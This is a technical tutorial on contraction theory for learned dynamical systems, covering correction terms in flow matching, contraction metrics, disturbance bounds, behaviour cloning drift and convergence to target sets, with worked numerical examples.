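# Contraction Analysis of Learned Dynamical Systems: When a Correction Term Makes Trajectories Converge

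## Learned dynamics, policies and the kinds of convergence

Contraction theory is a part of control theory that studies when the trajectories of a system converge on one another. The basic test is whether the distance between any two nearby trajectories shrinks at some minimum rate everywhere in a region. If it does, then, under mild conditions on the region, all trajectories that stay in it converge. The test doesn't require knowing in advance where the trajectories will end up, which makes it attractive for systems whose equations are learned from data. Designers often add a correction term to such a system, an extra velocity that pushes the state toward a chosen set, such as the surface on which a physical constraint holds or the region that the training data cover. Whether this term makes trajectories converge, and in what sense, depends a good deal on the learned system.

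### States, plants and closed loops

The state x is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment. For a robot arm, it might hold the joint angles and joint velocities. A vector field f assigns a velocity to every state, and a trajectory is a path x(t) that follows those velocities, so ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of x over time.

In control engineering, a plant is the physical or simulated system that a controller acts on. Its equation has the form ẋ = g(x, u), where u is an input such as a set of motor torques. A policy π picks an input for each state, u = π(x). Substituting the policy into the plant's equation gives the closed loop, ẋ = g(x, π(x)), which has no free input and is again an ordinary vector field. Some papers use discrete time steps and write x_{k+1} in place of ẋ; the ideas below also apply in that case.

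### Three things that people call learned

A network can learn a model of how a plant moves, predicting ẋ from x and u. Errors in the model harm any controller an engineer designs from it, but they don't change the plant's own dynamics.

A network can also learn a vector field that serves as the motion plan. Here f(x) is the robot's desired velocity at x, which a lower-level controller must produce. Flow matching, a way of training generative models, uses a vector field similarly, to carry a random starting point to a finished sample, such as an image or a robot action. This happens in generation time, the sampler's internal time, whereas the plant moves in physical time, so proving convergence in one does not prove it in the other.

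The network can instead learn the policy π. The trajectories that matter then follow the closed-loop vector field, which nobody has written down and which depends on the plant as much as on the network.

The correction term fits most directly onto a vector field. Write f for the nominal dynamics, meaning the field before any correction, and S for the target set. The corrected system is

ẋ = f(x) + c(x),

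where c(x) points toward S and is zero on S. If S is the horizontal axis of the plane, c(x) = (0, −kx₂) with k > 0 will do. Velocities then split into a normal component, toward or away from S, and a tangential component along it.

Two methods from autumn 2026 use corrections of this kind in flow matching. *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* (2026) sets the velocity to v = Pw − αr, where w is the network's output, P keeps only its tangential component, r is the state's offset from the set and α is a gain. *Manifold Attracting Flow Matching* (2026) starts from a constraint h(x) = 0 with Jacobian J (the matrix of partial derivatives of h) and picks the velocity u closest to w that satisfies Ju = −κh. For a state moving with that velocity, h decays as exp(−κt). When the rows of J are linearly independent, the solution is

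u = [w − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jw] − κJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹h.

The bracket is the learned velocity with its normal component removed, and the last term is the pull toward the set. So both methods alter the learned field before they add the correction. Adding c to f directly keeps the learned normal component, which may oppose the pull.

### Four kinds of convergence

An equilibrium is a state with zero velocity. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. For example, ẋ = −x has an equilibrium at 0, and its solutions x(t) = x(0)exp(−t) decay to 0. The standard proof of asymptotic stability uses a Lyapunov function, which is smallest at the equilibrium and decreases along every other trajectory, like energy in a system with friction.

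A system is contracting when there are constants C and λ > 0 such that the distance between any two trajectories at time t is at most C·exp(−λt) times their initial distance. The constant λ is the contraction rate. A contracting system need not have an equilibrium. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give the example ẋ = −x + exp(t), whose solutions are x(t) = exp(t)/2 + (x(0) − 1/2)exp(−t). Every solution grows without bound, but the distance between any two shrinks as exp(−t).

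The distinction hardly matters in linear systems, because the difference between two solutions of ẋ = Ax is itself a solution, so if all solutions go to zero, their differences do too. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016) note in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* that stable linear systems satisfy all the usual convergence notions, and that these notions differ only for nonlinear systems. The distinction matters here because a neural network is nonlinear.

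Another example from Tsukamoto and colleagues shows stability at a point without steady convergence of neighbours:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  ẋ₂ = −x₁² − x₂.

The squared distance to the origin, x₁² + x₂², has time derivative −2(x₁² + x₂²), because the cross terms cancel. Every trajectory therefore approaches the origin as exp(−t), exactly as in ẋ = −x. Two nearby trajectories can still move apart as they approach it. If one starts at (0, 3) and the other at (ε, 3), the Jacobian entry that governs their horizontal gap is −1 + x₂, so the gap grows while x₂ > 1. On the vertical axis x₂ = 3exp(−t), and integration gives a gap of ε·exp(3(1 − exp(−t)) − t) for small ε. The gap peaks at about 2.5ε at t ≈ 1.1 and shrinks back to ε only at t ≈ 2.8.

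Set convergence means that the distance from each trajectory to S goes to zero. For example, if f(x) = (x₁, 0), the correction is c(x) = (0, −x₂), and S is the horizontal axis, then the distance to S is |x₂|, which shrinks as exp(−t). Two trajectories on the axis, however, move apart as exp(t), because the correction acts only in the normal direction and does not affect motion along S. Aminzare and Sontag (2014), in *Contraction methods for nonlinear systems*, call the convergence of any two trajectories a "far stronger requirement" than attraction to a target set. *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* similarly warns that its theorems guarantee that samples reach the constraint surface, but not that they have the right distribution along it.

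The remaining property is bounded response to bounded disturbance. Let ẋ = −x + d(t), where the disturbance d never exceeds D in size. Then |x(t)| ≤ exp(−t)|x(0)| + D(1 − exp(−t)), so the state ends up within D of zero and the starting point drops out. Control theorists call this input-to-state stability. The version for pairs of trajectories is incremental input-to-state stability, and Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025), in *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, define a form of it by the bound

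‖x′_t − x_t‖ ≤ β(‖x′_0 − x_0‖, t) + γ(max ‖δu_k‖).

Here x is the undisturbed trajectory and x′ is a trajectory with input disturbances δu_k. The term β decays to zero with time, while γ grows with the size of the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none.

Incremental input-to-state stability is much harder to satisfy. Pfrommer and colleagues describe a system in the plane that, at each step, shrinks the state by a factor below 1 and rotates it, counterclockwise in the right half-plane and clockwise in the left. The system is input-to-state stable because every trajectory spirals in to the origin. But two states just either side of the vertical axis, below the origin, move away in opposite directions. With a shrink factor of 0.99, a rotation of 0.1 radians and a starting distance of 1 from the origin, an arbitrarily small gap between them grows to about 1.5 in ten steps.

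Disturbance bounds are useful for learned systems because d can stand for the learning error. Tsukamoto and colleagues base much of their tutorial on this substitution. Suppose the true dynamics contract at rate λ with C = 1, and the learned velocity is off by at most D. The learned and true trajectories then end up at most D/λ apart. For example, an error of at most 0.1 and a rate of 2 give a gap of at most 0.05. However, the error must stay within D at every state the learned system visits, and a low average error on the training data does not establish that.

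### How contraction reached control

In 1949, before contraction analysis had its name, the mathematician D. C. Lewis gave a differential condition under which any two solutions of a system must approach each other. Jouffroy concludes in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis* that most of the later results were already there. Germund Dahlquist used related tools in a 1958 thesis to study numerical methods for differential equations. Pavlov and van de Wouw (2017) recount in *Convergent Systems* that the term "convergence" dates from the 1950s in the Soviet Union, where B. P. Demidovich extended the notion from periodic systems to general ones. Demidovich's sufficient condition uses one constant positive definite matrix P and requires that PJ + JᵀP, where J is now the Jacobian of the vector field, stay below a fixed negative definite matrix at every state. Control engineers took up the subject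 in earnest after a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine. That paper lets the matrix vary with state and time, which makes it a contraction metric, and concentrates on the dynamics of infinitesimal differences, where the methods of linear systems apply. Lohmiller's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Contraction analysis of nonlinear systems*, names as a central feature the ability to treat convergence separately from where the system converges. *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, by Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, describes applications that now include learned models and policies.

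### Local, regional and global guarantees

A local guarantee holds in some neighbourhood of an equilibrium or a trajectory, often of unknown size. A regional guarantee holds on a specified set, and a global one holds on the whole state space. For the two-dimensional system above, the guarantee depends on the region. Inside any disc of radius R < 1 around the origin, trajectories contract at a rate of at least 1 − R, and the gaps between them do not grow initially. In a disc of any larger radius R, trajectories still converge on one another, but the best simple bound has C = exp(R), so the gaps may widen first. No single C works over the whole plane. For example, a pair that starts at height 10 on the vertical axis separates by a factor of about 800 before it closes.

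Regional guarantees apply only to trajectories that stay in the region, a condition that is easy to overlook. Aminzare and Sontag's basic theorem covers two solutions that remain in a convex region where the contraction test holds, but not solutions that leave it. Each disc in the example is forward-invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves, because the distance to the origin always falls. Where no such argument is available, authors tend to assume that trajectories stay in the region. *Manifold-Stable Flow Matching*, for instance, proves convergence to a known surface assuming that the solution remains in a neighbourhood where projection onto the surface is smooth.

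Pavlov and van de Wouw call a system "convergent" if it has a unique solution that stays bounded over all past and future time and attracts every other solution. The system ẋ = −x + exp(t) contracts but is not convergent in this sense, because it has no bounded solution. On a closed and bounded forward-invariant region, however, (uniform) convergence and incremental stability coincide.

Most guarantees for learned systems can only be regional, since the training data cover only part of the state space.

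### Behaviour cloning and drift

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert. It uses supervised learning on recorded state-action pairs to train a network to output the expert's action at each recorded state. For continuous actions, the usual loss is the squared distance between the network's action and the expert's (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

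The loss measures error at the states the expert visited, but a policy running by itself can reach different ones. This mismatch is called covariate shift. Any small mistake, whether from limited data, sensor noise or a clumsy demonstration, moves the state slightly off the expert's path. The training data are thinner there, so the next mistake is likely to be larger and to move the state further away. Santana gives the example of a learner that slightly misjudges a turn around an obstacle and ends up in a dead end the expert never entered.

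A one-dimensional plant shows how severe this problem can be. The plant is x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, and the expert uses u = −1.5x, which halves the state at every step. If all the demonstrations start at x = 0, they stay there, and the only recorded pair is state 0 with action 0. A policy that outputs 0 everywhere fits these data perfectly, because they contain no record of how the expert recovers from a disturbance. If the state is then moved to 0.01, the expert brings it back toward zero, but under the cloned policy it doubles at each step and passes 10 after ten steps.

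One remedy is to collect that record. In DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached, and the designer retrains the policy on the enlarged dataset. Santana reports that this led to fewer failed laps than behaviour cloning in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*. However, the method needs an expert who can be consulted repeatedly. A correction term is meant to address the same drift without an expert. The designer takes the region that the demonstrations cover as the target set S, and the correction pushes the state back toward S, where the data constrain the learned velocity. The correction is zero inside S, so whether neighbouring trajectories converge there depends only on the learned dynamics.

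## How contraction is proved

To find out whether neighbouring trajectories of ẋ = f(x) converge, compare a trajectory x(t) with one that starts a very small distance away, at x + δx. The second trajectory has velocity f(x + δx), which to first order equals f(x) + J(x)δx, where J is the Jacobian of f. Subtracting f(x) leaves an equation for the gap:

δẋ = J(x)δx.

This equation is linear in δx even when f is nonlinear, although the matrix J(x) changes as the trajectory moves. The squared length of the gap, |δx|² = δxᵀδx, changes at the rate

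d|δx|²/dt = 2δxᵀJδx = δxᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δx.

Only the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, affects the length, because the rest of J just rotates the gap. Now suppose that at every state the symmetric part is at most −λI for some λ > 0, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is at most −λ. Then d|δx|²/dt ≤ −2λ|δx|², and so

|δx(t)| ≤ exp(−λt)|δx(0)|.

For the earlier example ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁² − x₂, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is −1 + (x₂ + |x|)/2. Inside a disc of radius R around the origin, it never exceeds −1 + R, which gives the contraction rate of 1 − R for small discs. At the earlier starting point (0, 3), it equals 2, so the test fails.

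### From small gaps to large ones

Pham (2007), in *An elementary proof of the contraction theorem*, objects that contraction theory had relied on the "infinitesimal displacement" δx without explicitly defining it, and replaces it with an ordinary derivative. Join two starting states a and b by a smooth path, and label the points on the path by a number u between 0 and 1. Let every point move with the system, and write x(t, u) for the position at time t of the point with label u. The derivative ∂x/∂u takes over the role of δx. It obeys the same equation, since the order of differentiation does not matter:

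∂/∂t (∂x/∂u) = ∂/∂u f(x) = J(x) ∂x/∂u.

The length of the path is the integral of |∂x/∂u| over u. Each small piece shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt), so the whole path does too. If the path starts as the straight line from a to b, its initial length is |a − b|. It may bend later, but its ends are never further apart than its length. The distance between the two trajectories is therefore at most exp(−λt)|a − b|, which is contraction with C = 1.

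A second proof skips the moving path. Let v = y − x be the gap between two trajectories, of any size. The difference f(y) − f(x) equals the average of J along the straight segment from x to y, multiplied by v. If the symmetric part of J is at most −λI everywhere on that segment, then

(y − x)ᵀ(f(y) − f(x)) ≤ −λ|y − x|²,

and the left side is half the rate of change of |y − x|². This inequality, a one-sided Lipschitz condition, contains no derivatives. That is convenient for networks built from rectified linear units, which have kinks where no Jacobian exists. Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability*, extend contraction theory to vector fields that are only continuous. For smooth fields on an open, convex, forward-invariant region, they also prove that the implications run in both directions. If every gap shrinks at rate λ from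 the first moment, the Jacobian must pass the test.

### Contraction metrics

It follows that a system in which some gaps widen briefly before they close will fail the Euclidean test, however fast they close afterwards. To cover such systems, one can measure length differently. Replace |δx|² by δxᵀM(x)δx, where M(x) is a positive definite matrix that may vary with the state. Differentiating this product gives one term for the change in M and two for the change in δx, so the new squared length shrinks at rate 2λ if

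Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM ≤ −2λM.

Here Ṁ = Σᵢ (∂M/∂xᵢ)fᵢ(x) is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. A matrix M that satisfies the inequality is called a contraction metric. Tsukamoto and colleagues write M = ΘᵀΘ, so the metric corresponds to a change of coordinates δz = Θδx for small gaps. The test in the new coordinates is again the Euclidean one.

Users of the result generally want the ordinary distance, so they have to convert back. Suppose that m₁I ≤ M(x) ≤ m₂I at every state, for positive constants m₁ and m₂. Measured with M, a gap is then between √m₁ and √m₂ times its ordinary length. Converting once at the start and once at the end gives

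|y(t) − x(t)| ≤ √(m₂/m₁) · exp(−λt) · |y(0) − x(0)|.

The factor √(m₂/m₁) is the overshoot, an upper limit on how much a gap can widen before it closes.

Mao, Dong and Chen (2026), in *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, include the two bounds in the definition of contraction to exclude cases where distances shrink only in the metric. For example, under ẋ = x on the states x ≥ 1, the gap between any two trajectories grows as exp(t). Yet the metric M(x) = 1/x⁴ satisfies the contraction inequality with λ = 1, because Ṁ = −4M and 2MJ = 2M. The distance between a and b in this metric is |1/a − 1/b|, which shrinks as exp(−t). But M has no positive lower bound as x grows, so this shrinking does not imply that the actual distance shrinks.

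A metric that varies with the state can prove contraction when the Euclidean test fails. One such metric for the two-dimensional system above is M(x) = exp(2|x|)I. Its kink at the origin does not affect the argument, because no other trajectory reaches the origin in finite time. Since |x| decays as exp(−t), Ṁ = −2|x|M. The other two terms are at most 2(−1 + |x|)M, so the sum is at most −2M and the system contracts at rate 1 on a disc of any radius R. On that disc M lies between I and exp(2R)I, which gives the overshoot of exp(R) mentioned earlier. The metric gives large weight to gaps far from the origin, where they are about to widen, and less as the trajectories move inward.

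Aminzare and Sontag show that every stable linear system contracts in some weighted Euclidean norm. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove a converse for nonlinear systems, that a suitable matrix exists if all small gaps decay exponentially. They construct the matrix by solving a differential equation along each trajectory. A system may therefore be contracting even if one particular M fails to show it. The construction is little help in finding M because it requires knowing the trajectories and the decay in advance, so in practice engineers search for a metric numerically.

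### A worked example

Consider the linear system ẋ = Jx with

J = [[−1, 3], [0, −1]].

Both eigenvalues are −1, so every solution goes to zero. The symmetric part is [[−1, 1.5], [1.5, −1]], whose eigenvalues are 0.5 and −2.5. Because one of these is positive, the Euclidean test fails, and some gaps between solutions grow at first.

Now try M = diag(1, s²), which amounts to measuring x₂ in units 1/s as large. In the new coordinates the matrix becomes [[−1, 3/s], [0, −1]], and the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is −1 + 1.5/s. The system passes for any s above 1.5, at rate 1 − 1.5/s and with overshoot s:

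| Metric M | Rate λ | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| identity | test fails (largest eigenvalue 0.5) | – |
| diag(1, 9) | 0.5 | 3 |
| diag(1, 36) | 0.75 | 6 |

A larger s brings the rate closer to 1 but increases the overshoot. No metric of this form reaches a rate of 1, because the exact solution contains a term 3t·exp(−t), which decays slightly more slowly than exp(−t). The overshoots are also overestimates. Computing the matrix exponential directly shows that no gap in this system widens by more than about 24 percent.

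Negative eigenvalues of J at every state do not prove that a nonlinear system is contracting, because J changes along the trajectory. Suppose the Jacobian alternates between J and its transpose, switching every 0.75 time units. Its eigenvalues are −1 at all times, yet the gap between two trajectories grows by 54 percent over each full cycle in the worst direction. A contraction metric rules this out because the same function M must satisfy the contraction condition for every Jacobian along the trajectory.

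The example is also the simplest kind of cascade, in which one part of the state (here x₂) drives another (x₁) without feedback. The same weighting works for larger cascades. If the two parts contract at rates λ₁ and λ₂ and the coupling has size at most k, weighting the driving part by s² gives a contraction metric when s exceeds k/(2√(λ₁λ₂)). Simpson-Porco and Bullo state in *Contraction Theory on Riemannian Manifolds* that a cascade of two contracting systems on closed and bounded regions always contracts in some metric. If the driven part also feeds back into the driving part, their result requires a further condition that keeps the coupling weak.

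### Disturbances and learning error

The bound D/λ for learned systems comes from the same calculation with one more term. Let x follow ẋ = f(x) and let y follow ẏ = f(y) + d, where d is a disturbance of size at most D. In the Euclidean metric, contraction closes the gap at a speed of at least λ|y − x|, and the disturbance opens it at a speed of at most D. So

d|y − x|/dt ≤ −λ|y − x| + D,

which integrates to

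|y(t) − x(t)| ≤ exp(−λt)|y(0) − x(0)| + (D/λ)(1 − exp(−λt)).

As the effect of the starting gap fades, the bound tends to D/λ. With a general metric, the overshoot factor √(m₂/m₁) multiplies both terms, so the final gap is at most √(m₂/m₁)·D/λ. Tsukamoto and colleagues prove this by drawing a path between the two trajectories and giving each point on it a share of the disturbance, from none at one end to all at the other.

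A faster rate does not always give a better bound, because the bound also depends on the overshoot. In the worked example, diag(1, 9) gives a final gap of at most 3D/0.5 = 6D, while diag(1, 36) has a faster rate but gives 6D/0.75 = 8D. Among metrics of the form diag(1, s²), diag(1, 9) gives the smallest bound. A constant disturbance of size D acting on x₂ moves the equilibrium from the origin to (3D, D), about 3.2D away. Using the rate of 1 from the eigenvalues and ignoring the overshoot would give a bound of only D.

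When d is the learning error, only one of the two systems, the true one or the learned one, needs to contract, and the error matters only along the other's trajectory. If the true dynamics f contract, the disturbance is f̂(y) − f(y), where y is on the trajectory of the learned model f̂. That trajectory may pass through states with little data. If the learned model contracts instead, the error matters along the true trajectory, where an engineer can collect measurements.

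A learned model can have a low average error and still have trajectories that end far from the true equilibrium. Suppose the true dynamics are ẋ = −x, which contract at rate 1 toward the equilibrium at 0, and the training data are spread evenly over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The learned velocity is exact except for a narrow triangular bump between 0.4 and 0.6, where it is too high by up to 0.6. The average absolute error over the data is then 0.03. A learned trajectory that starts at x = 1 moves left into the bump and stops at x ≈ 0.51, where the error cancels the true velocity. This is within the bound of 0.6 obtained by using the maximum error as D, but well outside the 0.03 that the average error would give.

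In the Euclidean case, a sharper bound on the part of the final gap due to the disturbance is the integral of exp(−λ(t − s))|d(s)| over past times s. A large error does little harm if the trajectory passes through it quickly, since contraction erases its effect within a few multiples of 1/λ. The bound therefore depends on how long the trajectory spends at each state, whereas the training loss weights states by how often they occur in the data. In the example, the trajectory never leaves the bump, so the error there affects it permanently, even though those states are rare in the data.

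Random noise needs separate treatment because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. Tsukamoto and colleagues instead bound the mean squared distance between two noisy trajectories. The bound settles at a level proportional to the noise variance and to m₂/m₁, and inversely proportional to λ. If M varies with the state, the contraction inequality must also hold with some margin, since noise moves the state through regions where M differs.

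### The region where the test holds

The inequality on M and J is a condition at individual states. A designer can check it on any region, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that all trajectories in that region converge to each other. *Notes on stable learning with piecewise-linear basis functions* (Lohmiller, Gassert and Slotine, 2018) states the regional theorem for an invariant set in the Euclidean metric without a condition on the set's shape, which is too general if taken literally. For example, the system ẋ = x − x³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1. The set made up of the intervals from −1.2 to −0.8 and from 0.8 to 1.2 is forward-invariant, and the Jacobian 1 − 3x² is at most −0.92 throughout it. Two trajectories in the same interval converge, but two in different intervals end up a distance of 2 apart. Any path between the intervals passes through states between them where the Jacobian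 is positive.

As Mao and colleagues put it, the proof requires a connecting path that stays in the region as it moves with the system. A convex, forward-invariant region is enough, because convexity puts the initial straight path inside the region and forward invariance keeps every point of the path there. With a constant metric, the second proof uses only the straight segment between the two current states, so other trajectories can leave the region, as in Aminzare and Sontag's theorem.

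A robot's demonstrations often cover a region that is not convex, for instance when they go around an obstacle. Simpson-Porco and Bullo's theorem allows for this. It assumes a forward-invariant region in which solutions exist for all time and any two points are connected by a path at most K times as long as the distance between them. The bound on the distance between trajectories then gains a factor of K, which can be large. For example, two corridors might run along either side of a wall 1 metre long and 0.1 metres thick, joined only at one end. At the other end, two points facing each other across the wall are 0.1 metres apart, but the shortest path between them is 2.1 metres long, so K is at least 21.

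Contraction is impossible on regions of some shapes. On a closed, forward-invariant region that meets these conditions, a time-invariant contracting system has exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory in the region converges to it. (This does not apply to the earlier system ẋ = −x + exp(t), which depends on time.) The flow therefore gradually shrinks the whole region to a single point, which cannot happen to a ring around an obstacle. Simpson-Porco and Bullo conclude that no vector field contracts on the whole of a closed, bounded space without edges, such as the circle of angles of a freely turning joint. A single time-invariant motion plan therefore cannot contract over demonstrations that surround an obstacle, or that end at two different goals.

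The region must also stay forward-invariant under the disturbance. Suppose a system contracts at rate λ in the Euclidean metric on a ball of radius r around its equilibrium. At the edge of the ball, the velocity has an inward component of at least λr, so a disturbance cannot push the state out if its bound D is at most λr. With λ = 2 and r = 0.1, for example, the learned velocity may be off by up to 0.2. If D is larger, the state may leave the region where contraction has been checked, and the D/λ bound no longer applies. For a constant metric M, the same argument works with an ellipsoid in place of the ball.

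### Other norms

The Euclidean norm and its weighted versions are not the only options. For any vector norm, the matrix measure of A (also called the logarithmic norm) is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0,

where ‖·‖ is the corresponding matrix norm. For a small time h, I + hA is the map that ẋ = Ax applies to a gap, so μ(A) is the fastest rate at which any gap can grow at that instant. If μ(J(x)) ≤ −λ throughout a convex region, trajectories that stay there contract at rate λ in that norm, with no overshoot. For the Euclidean norm, μ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part, which gives back the original test.

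Aminzare and Sontag list the formulas for three common norms, which give very different results for the matrix A = [[−1, 0], [6, −7]]:

| Norm | Matrix measure | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| sum of absolute values | largest column total | 5 |
| Euclidean | largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part | 0.24 |
| largest absolute value | largest row total | −1 |

Each row or column total is the diagonal entry, with its sign, plus the absolute values of the other entries. The system ẋ = Ax contracts at rate 1 in the maximum norm but fails the other two tests. Converting to Euclidean distance adds an overshoot factor of at most √n for a state with n components, about 1.4 here. Row and column totals also take little computation, since they need no eigenvalues. Davydov and colleagues argue that, for large networks, the maximum norm may also capture the effect of bounded disturbances more accurately.

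Matrix measures obey μ(A + B) ≤ μ(A) + μ(B). The Jacobian of f(x) + c(x) is the sum of the Jacobians of f and c, so a correction term with measure at most −k can offset a learned field with measure at most b whenever k > b. However, the correction must shrink gaps between trajectories in every direction.

### Discrete time

Digital controllers act in steps, and so do the samplers of generative models. For x_{k+1} = F(x_k), write A for the Jacobian of F. The contraction condition becomes

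AᵀM(x_{k+1})A ≤ ρ²M(x_k) for some ρ < 1,

and each step multiplies the metric length of a gap by at most ρ. If each step adds an error of at most D, the final gap is at most √(m₂/m₁)·D/(1 − ρ). In the behaviour-cloning example, the expert halved the state at every step, so ρ = 0.5. A policy whose action differs from the expert's by at most 0.01 at every state it visits ends up within 0.02 of zero. The cloned policy that always outputs 0 violates that condition as soon as |x| exceeds 0.0067, since the expert's action there is −1.5x.

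A vector field can contract in continuous time and still diverge when a computer runs it in steps. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, replaces ẋ = f(x) by x_{k+1} = x_k + h·f(x_k), whose Jacobian is A = I + hJ. The system ẋ = −x contracts in continuous time, but with h = 3 each Euler step multiplies the state by −2. Suppose the symmetric part of J is at most −λI and J never stretches a vector by more than a factor L. One step then multiplies the squared length of a gap by at most 1 − 2hλ + h²L², which is below 1 only if h < 2λ/L². The L² term includes the rotating part of J, which had no effect on contraction in continuous time. With λ = 1 and L = 10, the step must be shorter than 0.02 for this bound to guarantee contraction.

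## Convergence to a set

The contraction test requires gaps between neighbouring trajectories to shrink in every direction, including directions along the target set S. If the aim is only to bring the state to S, a weaker test that the distance to S shrinks is enough.

### Flat target sets

The simplest target set is a subspace S, such as a line or plane through the origin. Let the rows of a matrix V be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions perpendicular to S. Then S is the set of states with Vx = 0, and the distance from x to S is |Vx|. For example, if S is the horizontal axis of the plane, then V = (0, 1) and Vx is the height x₂.

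Write z = Vx for the normal part of the state and x_S for the projection of x onto S, so that x = x_S + Vᵀz. Suppose also that S is invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts on S stays on it. The velocity on S then has no normal component, so Vf(x_S) = 0 and

ż = Vf(x) = V[f(x_S + Vᵀz) − f(x_S)].

As in the second proof of contraction, the difference in brackets equals the average of the Jacobian J along the segment from x_S to x, multiplied by Vᵀz. The matrix that governs z is therefore an average of VJVᵀ, which describes how normal displacements affect normal velocities and leaves out everything else in J. If the matrix measure of VJVᵀ is at most −c at every state, for some c > 0, then

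|Vx(t)| ≤ exp(−ct)|Vx(0)|,

and every trajectory converges to S at rate c. Pham and Slotine (2007), in *Stable Concurrent Synchronization in Dynamic System Networks*, proved this for the Euclidean norm. Cisneros-Velarde, Jafarpour and Bullo (2020), in *Distributed and time-varying primal-dual dynamics via contraction analysis*, state it for any norm.

The method is called partial contraction. Pham and Slotine apply the full contraction test to an auxiliary system, ẏ = Vf(x_S(t) + Vᵀy), where x_S(t) comes from the actual trajectory. Both z(t) and 0 are solutions of this system, so if it contracts, z(t) must go to 0.

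Their application was synchronization, where S is the set of states in which several coupled systems agree. Take two copies of the earlier system ẋ = x − x³ and let each one pull the other toward itself:

ẋ₁ = x₁ − x₁³ + (x₂ − x₁),  ẋ₂ = x₂ − x₂³ + (x₁ − x₂).

Here S is the line x₁ = x₂, V = (1, −1)/√2, and VJVᵀ = −1 − 3(x₁² + x₂²)/2. This is at most −1, so the copies come together at a rate of at least 1. They may settle at −1 or at 1 depending on where they start, so the pair as a whole does not contract.

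Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues also treat the case c = 0. Trajectories still converge to S if the matrix measure is negative on S itself, though not necessarily at an exponential rate. This covers corrections of limited strength, such as ẋ₂ = −tanh(x₂). The height then never falls faster than 1 per unit of time, and a state at height 10 takes about 9 time units to reach height 1.

### Set convergence without contraction, and the reverse

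The earlier system ẋ₁ = x₁, ẋ₂ = −x₂ passes the test for the horizontal axis with c = 1, since VJVᵀ = −1, even though its trajectories separate along the axis.

The opposite case is ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = 1 − x₂. This system contracts at rate 1, and every trajectory converges to the point (0, 1), at distance 1 from the axis. The matrix VJVᵀ is again −1 at every state. The only assumption that fails is invariance, because the velocity on the axis has an upward component of 1. Adding a constant velocity doesn't change the Jacobian, which describes only how velocities differ between neighbouring states, so a condition on J alone cannot show where the trajectories end up.

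If S is closed and invariant, contraction does imply set convergence. A trajectory that starts in S stays there, and all other trajectories converge to that trajectory and therefore to S. When the system does not depend on time, all trajectories converge to a single point of S.

Invariance is a serious requirement for a learned field. A correction term vanishes on S, so the corrected velocity there is just the learned velocity f(x). If f has a normal component on S, the corrected system leaves S too. When the normal component on S is at most D, the argument above gives

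d|z|/dt ≤ −c|z| + D,

in the Euclidean norm, so the state ends up within D/c of S. In the example this bound is 1, which is exactly the final distance.

### Motion along the set

Even with an invariant set, partial contraction says nothing about how the state moves along S. Jafarpour, Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2020), in *Weak and Semi-Contraction for Network Systems and Diffusively-Coupled Oscillators*, give the example

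ẋ₁ = −x₁,  ẋ₂ = x₁x₂².

The target set is the vertical axis x₁ = 0, and every point on it is an equilibrium. The distance |x₁| shrinks as exp(−t), but a trajectory need not converge to a point on the axis. For example, the trajectory that starts at (1, 1) is (exp(−t), exp(t)), which approaches the axis while x₂ grows without bound.

Some trajectories of this system do not reach the axis. Starting from (1, 2), the solution satisfies 1/x₂ = exp(−t) − 1/2, so x₂ becomes infinite at t ≈ 0.69, when the distance to the axis has only halved. The convergence theorem therefore needs the assumption that solutions exist for all time, since the condition on VJVᵀ does not guarantee this.

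Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues prove that every trajectory converges to a point if S consists of equilibria and the distance between any two trajectories never grows. At any time t, the projection x_S is an equilibrium at distance |Vx(t)| from the state. Since distances don't grow, the trajectory stays within that distance of this equilibrium from then on. As |Vx(t)| goes to zero, the trajectory is confined to smaller and smaller balls, so it converges.

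### Semicontraction

Partial contraction compares each trajectory with S. One can also compare two trajectories with each other and ignore their separation along S. This can be done with a seminorm, which has the properties of a norm except that it may be zero for nonzero vectors. An example is |Vx|, which is zero for every vector along S. *Dual Seminorms, Ergodic Coefficients and Semicontraction Theory* (De Pasquale, Smith and colleagues, 2022) studies seminorms that measure distance to a subspace. If several agents each hold a number and S is the set where all the numbers are equal, the distance to S in the maximum norm is half the difference between the largest and smallest numbers. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9, the distance is 3.

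Jafarpour and colleagues call a system semicontracting if the corresponding matrix measure is at most −c throughout a convex region. For the seminorm |Vx|, this is the same condition on VJVᵀ as before. Its consequences depend on which form of invariance holds.

Suppose first that some shifted copy of S is invariant. Then every trajectory converges to that copy at rate c. For example, in the system ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = 1 − x₂, the line x₂ = 1 is invariant even though the line x₂ = 0 is not.

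Comparing any two trajectories requires a stronger condition. At every state, J must map vectors along S to vectors along S, so that moving the state along S leaves its normal velocity unchanged. The normal part of the state then evolves independently of the part along S, and the normal separation between any two trajectories shrinks at rate c. A time-invariant system that meets this condition on the whole space has an invariant translate of S.

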